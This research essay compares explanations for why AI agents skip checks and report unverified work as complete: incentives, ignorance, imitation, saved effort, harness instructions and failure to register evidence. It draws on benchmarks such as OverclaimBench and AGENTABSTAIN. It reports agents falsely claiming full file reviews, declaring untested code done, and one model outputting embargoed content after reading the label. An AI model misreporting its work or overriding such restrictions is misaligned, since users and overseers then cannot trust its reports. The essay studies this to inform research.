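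Greenblatt's one-year forecast runs until April 2027. The OverclaimBench results come from about five months into that year and from newer models, and Claude Opus 5 still falsely claimed a full reading in 36 of its 100 runs. These results don't settle his forecast, because he had tasks other than file reviews in mind. But an agent can tell which files it has opened far more easily than it can judge a piece of research, and many agents still misreported this.

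## Other explanations and the tests that would separate them

The argument about graders would lead us to expect agents to report unread files as reviewed. On this incentive account, agents skip checks because checking lowered their reward in training. At least six other causes could produce the same behaviour. Agents may not know that they need to check, or how. They may lose track of instructions in long contexts, copy the way people write status reports, or save effort because training taught them to. The software around them may tell them to stop, or they may see the evidence without registering it.

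### Agents that do not know what to check

Testing a program well takes skill, and an agent whose own tests all pass has no obvious reason to keep looking. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten coding agents 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from 140 open-source projects, in which each request built on the last. The agents completed 95% of requests given one at a time but only 51% in chains. Cuadron and Gupta attribute the drop to mistakes the agents missed. The agents tested and reviewed their code, but these checks were too weak to catch the mistakes, and an agent declared a request done once its own tests passed.

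In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), agents working in business software almost always reported success, whether their solution was right or wrong. A wrong field name produced an error message, but nothing warned an agent that it had broken a company policy. The paper suggests that training on code teaches agents to treat a task as finished once the code runs. If so, training still causes agents' ignorance of their mistakes, but through missing feedback rather than a penalty for bad news.

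If agents skip tests mainly because they don't know which test to run, naming the exact test should nearly solve the problem, whatever grader was used in training. The incentive account implies that even an agent skilled at testing would learn to avoid tests under the wrong grader. Ignorance also cannot explain the models in *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* that gave one cup as the answer while their notes still listed several possible cups.

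### Long contexts and human habits

By the time an agent finishes a long task, the instruction to test may be tens of thousands of words back. The files in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* fit in the context window, so overflow cannot explain its results, but a model can still neglect an instruction that is in the window.

Two observations suggest that forgetting does not fully explain why agents skip checks. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the files falsely claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of them, even though the first group had less text that could make them lose track of the instruction. The models in the cups task also answered too early in very short games, where they could still see their full history. If forgetting were the cause, repeating the instruction just before the agent finishes should make it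 check its work. A reminder seldom worked in the cups task, but the models had little to forget there, so reminders still need to be tested on long tasks.

Imitation is a simpler possibility. Programmers' notes on their changes usually describe what they did and rarely list what they left untested. A model that learned from such notes might end with "all tests pass" because such notes end that way. Imitation could also explain the missing end-to-end tests, because unit tests are saved in files that models can learn from, while a programmer who tests a game by playing one level usually leaves no text.

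Imitation would also explain why the form of a request matters so much. In one case, a single sentence naming a failure state made agents about ten times less dishonest. But the OverclaimBench prompts asked agents to state how they had scoped their review, as a human auditor would, and four fifths of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. If imitation is the cause, the habit should be present before reinforcement learning and change little under different graders.

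### Saved effort and instructions to stop

Experiments on mathematics show that length penalties make models check less. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* cites controlled studies in which training on short interactions led agents to stop early even when they could have continued. Reading 240 proofs is tedious, so an agent that tends to stop early would plausibly leave many unopened.

However, agents also stop early when looking barely reduces their reward, as in the cups task. In Pro-Worlds, the picture puzzles from the same study, untrained models used an average of between 5 and 18 of the 35 moves allowed and gave at least 95% of their answers too early. Saving effort does not explain false reports either, since admitting that some files remain unread takes only a sentence.

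The harness, the program that runs the model and supplies its tools, can add instructions that the user never sees. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* cites a July 2026 bug report in which a user reported that Claude Code gave Claude Opus 5, and no other model, an instruction not to start subagents unless the user asked. Opus 5 apparently never started one on its own, while Claude Sonnet 5 did in 61 of 100 runs. A hidden instruction to finish quickly could make a model skip tests in the same way, and users would blame the model.

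Differences between harnesses do not seem to explain the whole pattern. Four open-weight models that all ran in Claude Code gave misleading reports in 65 to 85% of their incomplete reviews, within the range for proprietary models in their own harnesses. On the AGENTABSTAIN tasks, open-weight models correctly held back less often than proprietary ones (53% vs. 62%). The two groups ran in different harnesses, but the gap remained when Liu and colleagues swapped the harnesses of four models. The harness explanation is the easiest to test, because removing a stop instruction should change the behaviour immediately, without any training.

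### Agents that see the answer and pass it by

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions where agents would come across them. For command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) and software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified), the solution was a file called "solution.sh" in the working directory. In AppWorld, the help text listed a command described as one that "returns the complete solution to this task". The table gives the range across three models.

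| Benchmark | Attempts in which the agent saw the solution | Attempts in which it used or opened the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

More reasoning increased use of the solution on two of the three benchmarks. When the researchers raised the reasoning setting of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, from low to high, it used the solution in 37% of attempts on Terminal-Bench, up from 11%, and in 17% on SWE-Bench Verified, up from 0.8%. Part of the increase came from the model seeing the file more often, but even among Terminal-Bench attempts in which it saw the file, use rose from 18% to 46%. On AppWorld, use stayed near zero at every setting. Giving agents a dedicated file editor improved their scores in most comparisons but made them less likely to open a solution they had seen.

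The agents may have avoided the file on purpose, perhaps because they suspected a trap or considered it off limits. Engländer and colleagues reject this explanation for two main reasons. First, they had a language model read the agents' reasoning in the three turns after each sighting, and it found no case of suspicion. On every benchmark, agents said they preferred their own approach in at most 5% of the cases where they left the file unused. Second, they argue that agents avoiding the file on purpose would not use it more when they reasoned longer.

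The agents could use the solution when something drew their attention to it. Asking them, when they found the solution, whether anything they had seen might be relevant raised use on Terminal-Bench from 37% to 53%. Telling them to find and run the file raised it to 95%.

The explanation that models failed to notice the solution fits some of these cases better than others. In more than 96% of the SWE-Bench Verified cases where the solution went unused, the reasoning never mentioned it. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b mentioned the solution in about half of such cases and then continued without using it. Even when the reasoning doesn't mention the solution, the model may have a trained habit of leaving answer files alone, since it could follow that habit without writing down a reason.

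Using the solution would have raised the agents' scores, so they had no incentive to overlook it. An agent that overlooks an error message may therefore be showing the same general neglect, and a user who later finds the message in the log cannot infer that the agent hid it. If this neglect explains unchecked work, agents should overlook welcome and unwelcome findings about equally often, whereas if incentives explain it, they should mainly overlook failures.

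Engländer and colleagues conclude that agents look for information they expect and ignore the rest. This limits the comparison with self-checking, because an agent that runs a test expects a result and so should notice a failure there more readily than a warning it comes across by chance.

The researchers suspect that training creates the neglect, because the demonstrations agents learn from rarely contain an observation that upsets the plan. They expect reinforcement learning to strengthen the neglect, but they tested only supervised fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned narrowly on AppWorld used the solution in at least one of ten attempts on 27% of AppWorld tasks, compared with 42% for a model trained on more varied work. Three efforts to train the neglect away did not increase use of the solution.

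Other agents notice a reason to stop and continue anyway. In the AGENTABSTAIN tasks where the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of failures to stop came after a tool had already shown the agent that reason. GPT-5.4 read out the label "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content.

What the user says can change how an agent treats the same evidence. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on tasks in which a search result showed that the requested action was wrong because another record still depended on the one in question. Agents went ahead in about two thirds of these cases. When the user had falsely claimed that no other records depended on it, agents went ahead in under a third, apparently because the claim gave them something to check.

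### Reading without acting, and acting without reading

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) separated looking from acting by varying how much the instructions left open. They gave ten models folders of public-service records, such as a city's participatory budget or a hospital's staffing plan. The folders contained problems to find, including pending reviews and gaps in the data.

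With open-ended prompts such as "Do what you want", agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or set themselves a task in only 18.7%. When told to write a short file summarising the files in the directory, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the records in only 50.0%, even though the records were the material they were supposed to summarise and each folder held only about ten of them.

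The first result partly reflects the set-up. Agents had no way to ask a user questions, and in 32.4% of open-ended runs they said they needed an instruction. The second may partly reflect a literal reading of the request, since a list of file names with a line about each could pass for a summary. But the agents were evidently able to read the records, because they almost always did so when nobody had asked for a product. They also were not saving effort, since they used 27% of turns across all runs to re-read files.

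These results suggest that agents follow explicit instructions but neglect implied ones. Training that rewards finished products could cause this even if no grader punished a failed check. Most of the ten models are small or old by current standards, so the rates may not apply to newer agents.

### What each explanation predicts

In the table, "free" means training deducts nothing for the steps or tokens a check uses, though the agent must still choose to run it. The bottom row covers only the studies already discussed, and other studies may have measured more.

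| Explanation | Does skipping rise during reinforcement learning? | Does it follow the visibility of failures? | Does it concentrate where failure is likely? | Does it vanish when the check is free? | Does it appear without such training? | Does the agent admit the gap when asked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive account | Yes, if checks lower reward | Yes | Yes | No | No | Depends on what training rewarded |
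| Ignorance | No, it falls with skill | No | Yes, if hard work is hard to test | No | Yes | Only if the question names the check |
| Long contexts | No | No | Only on long tasks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Imitation | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Saved effort | Yes, with a length penalty | No | No, the reverse | Yes | No | Yes |
| Harness | No | No | No | No | Yes, in the same harness | Yes |
| Failure to register | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes | Yes, once it looks again |
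| Data | Saved effort only | No cells | All cells, but ambiguous | Saved effort only | All cells, but indirect | All cells, but weak |

The missing data in the first two columns matter most. In experiments with length penalties, signs of checking became less common after training, while correctness rewards sometimes made checking more common. None of these studies measured how often an agent checked its work during training with a lenient grader, or compared graders that had access to failed tests with graders that did not.

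The third column separates the incentive account from the saved-effort account because the checking model predicts opposite patterns for them. Suppose an agent can repair 30% of its errors. If the grader catches a fifth of false claims, honest checking lowers expected reward by 0.16 when the work has a 70% chance of being right, but by only 0.035 when the chance is 95%. The pressure to skip checks is therefore strongest on doubtful work. If the grader is accurate but each check carries a penalty of 0.03, checking raises expected reward by 0.06 on the doubtful work and lowers it by 0.015 on the safer work, so an agent that has learned to save effort should skip checks on its safest work.

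Agents cheat and misreport more on hard tasks, but they also fail more often on those tasks, and the work is harder to test. Kang and colleagues found that reasoning models re-examined their answers more often on easy mathematics problems, the opposite of what we would expect if they were saving effort.

The data in the fourth column are the early answers in the cups task, which count against saved effort in that case.

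For models without such training, the best evidence comes from a study of a broader kind of carelessness. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on 90 computer tasks that a careful agent would question or stop. One request was to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder held two scripts, and agents often picked one by its name and ran it without opening it, which deleted every file. On average, the models blindly pursued the goal in 80.8% of tasks.

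Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, had rates of 84% and 89%. They probably had little reinforcement learning on agent tasks, so a habit of acting without looking does not seem to require such training. The models built for computer use did better, at 63% to 73%. However, DeepSeek-R1, which was trained heavily by reinforcement learning on other tasks, had the highest rate, at 96%. These figures reflect differences in size and ability as well as training, and most of the tasks involve more than a skipped check.

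Most of the explanations allow for an agent admitting the gap, so admissions do little to separate them. Greenblatt found that agents usually admitted it when he asked. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which an agent backed down after a user challenged its claim, and 69.3% of them involved overstated success. Because the collection includes only cases with an admission, it can't be used to estimate how often agents admit a false claim.

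### Several causes at once

Catching and reporting a fault takes several steps, and each can fail for a different reason. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of four steps: thinking to test, choosing a test that can reveal the fault, registering the result and reporting it honestly. If these chances are independent, the user learns of about 41% of faults. Making any one step always succeed raises that only to about 51%, so a real cause can look minor when researchers remove it alone.

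The causes can also strengthen one another. An agent that writes poor tests gets false alarms and seldom manages to fix its work, so honest checking earns less reward and training can discourage it. An agent may also first learn by imitation to report untested work confidently, and a lenient grader then reinforces this behavior.

The experiment with four graders would isolate the incentive account, because no other explanation implies that showing failed tests to the grader should by itself change how often an agent tests. To separate the remaining causes, researchers could add copies of the same model and change one other thing at a time:

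- Stop deducting reward for the steps and tokens that tests use. If the agent was saving effort, it should test more.
- Teach one copy to write good end-to-end tests before reinforcement learning begins. If ignorance was the problem, the improvement should last under any grader. Under the incentive account, a grader that makes testing unprofitable should wear it away.
- Fine-tune one copy on status reports that list what the writer did not test. Such disclosures should survive later training if agents were only copying human habits, but a grader that pays more for confident reports should remove them.
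- Plant both useful hints and signs of failure where the agent will see them. An agent that fails to register findings should neglect both, while a harmful incentive should make it neglect the signs of failure more as training proceeds.

Researchers can check whether long contexts or harness instructions are responsible without training a new model. They can run the same model again after repeating the request to test near the end of the task, in the case of long contexts, or after deleting the instruction to stop, in the case of harness instructions.

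*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity* raises another possible explanation, goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one only in training. If every training task is easy enough that the agent always does the work it reports, the reward never distinguishes doing the work from claiming it. The agent could then learn the goal of claiming completion, which would become apparent only when a user gave it a long, tedious task. A more accurate grader would not help, because the agent would make no false claims in training. To test this, researchers could train two copies of the agent with an accurate grader and include long, tedious tasks in only one copy's training.
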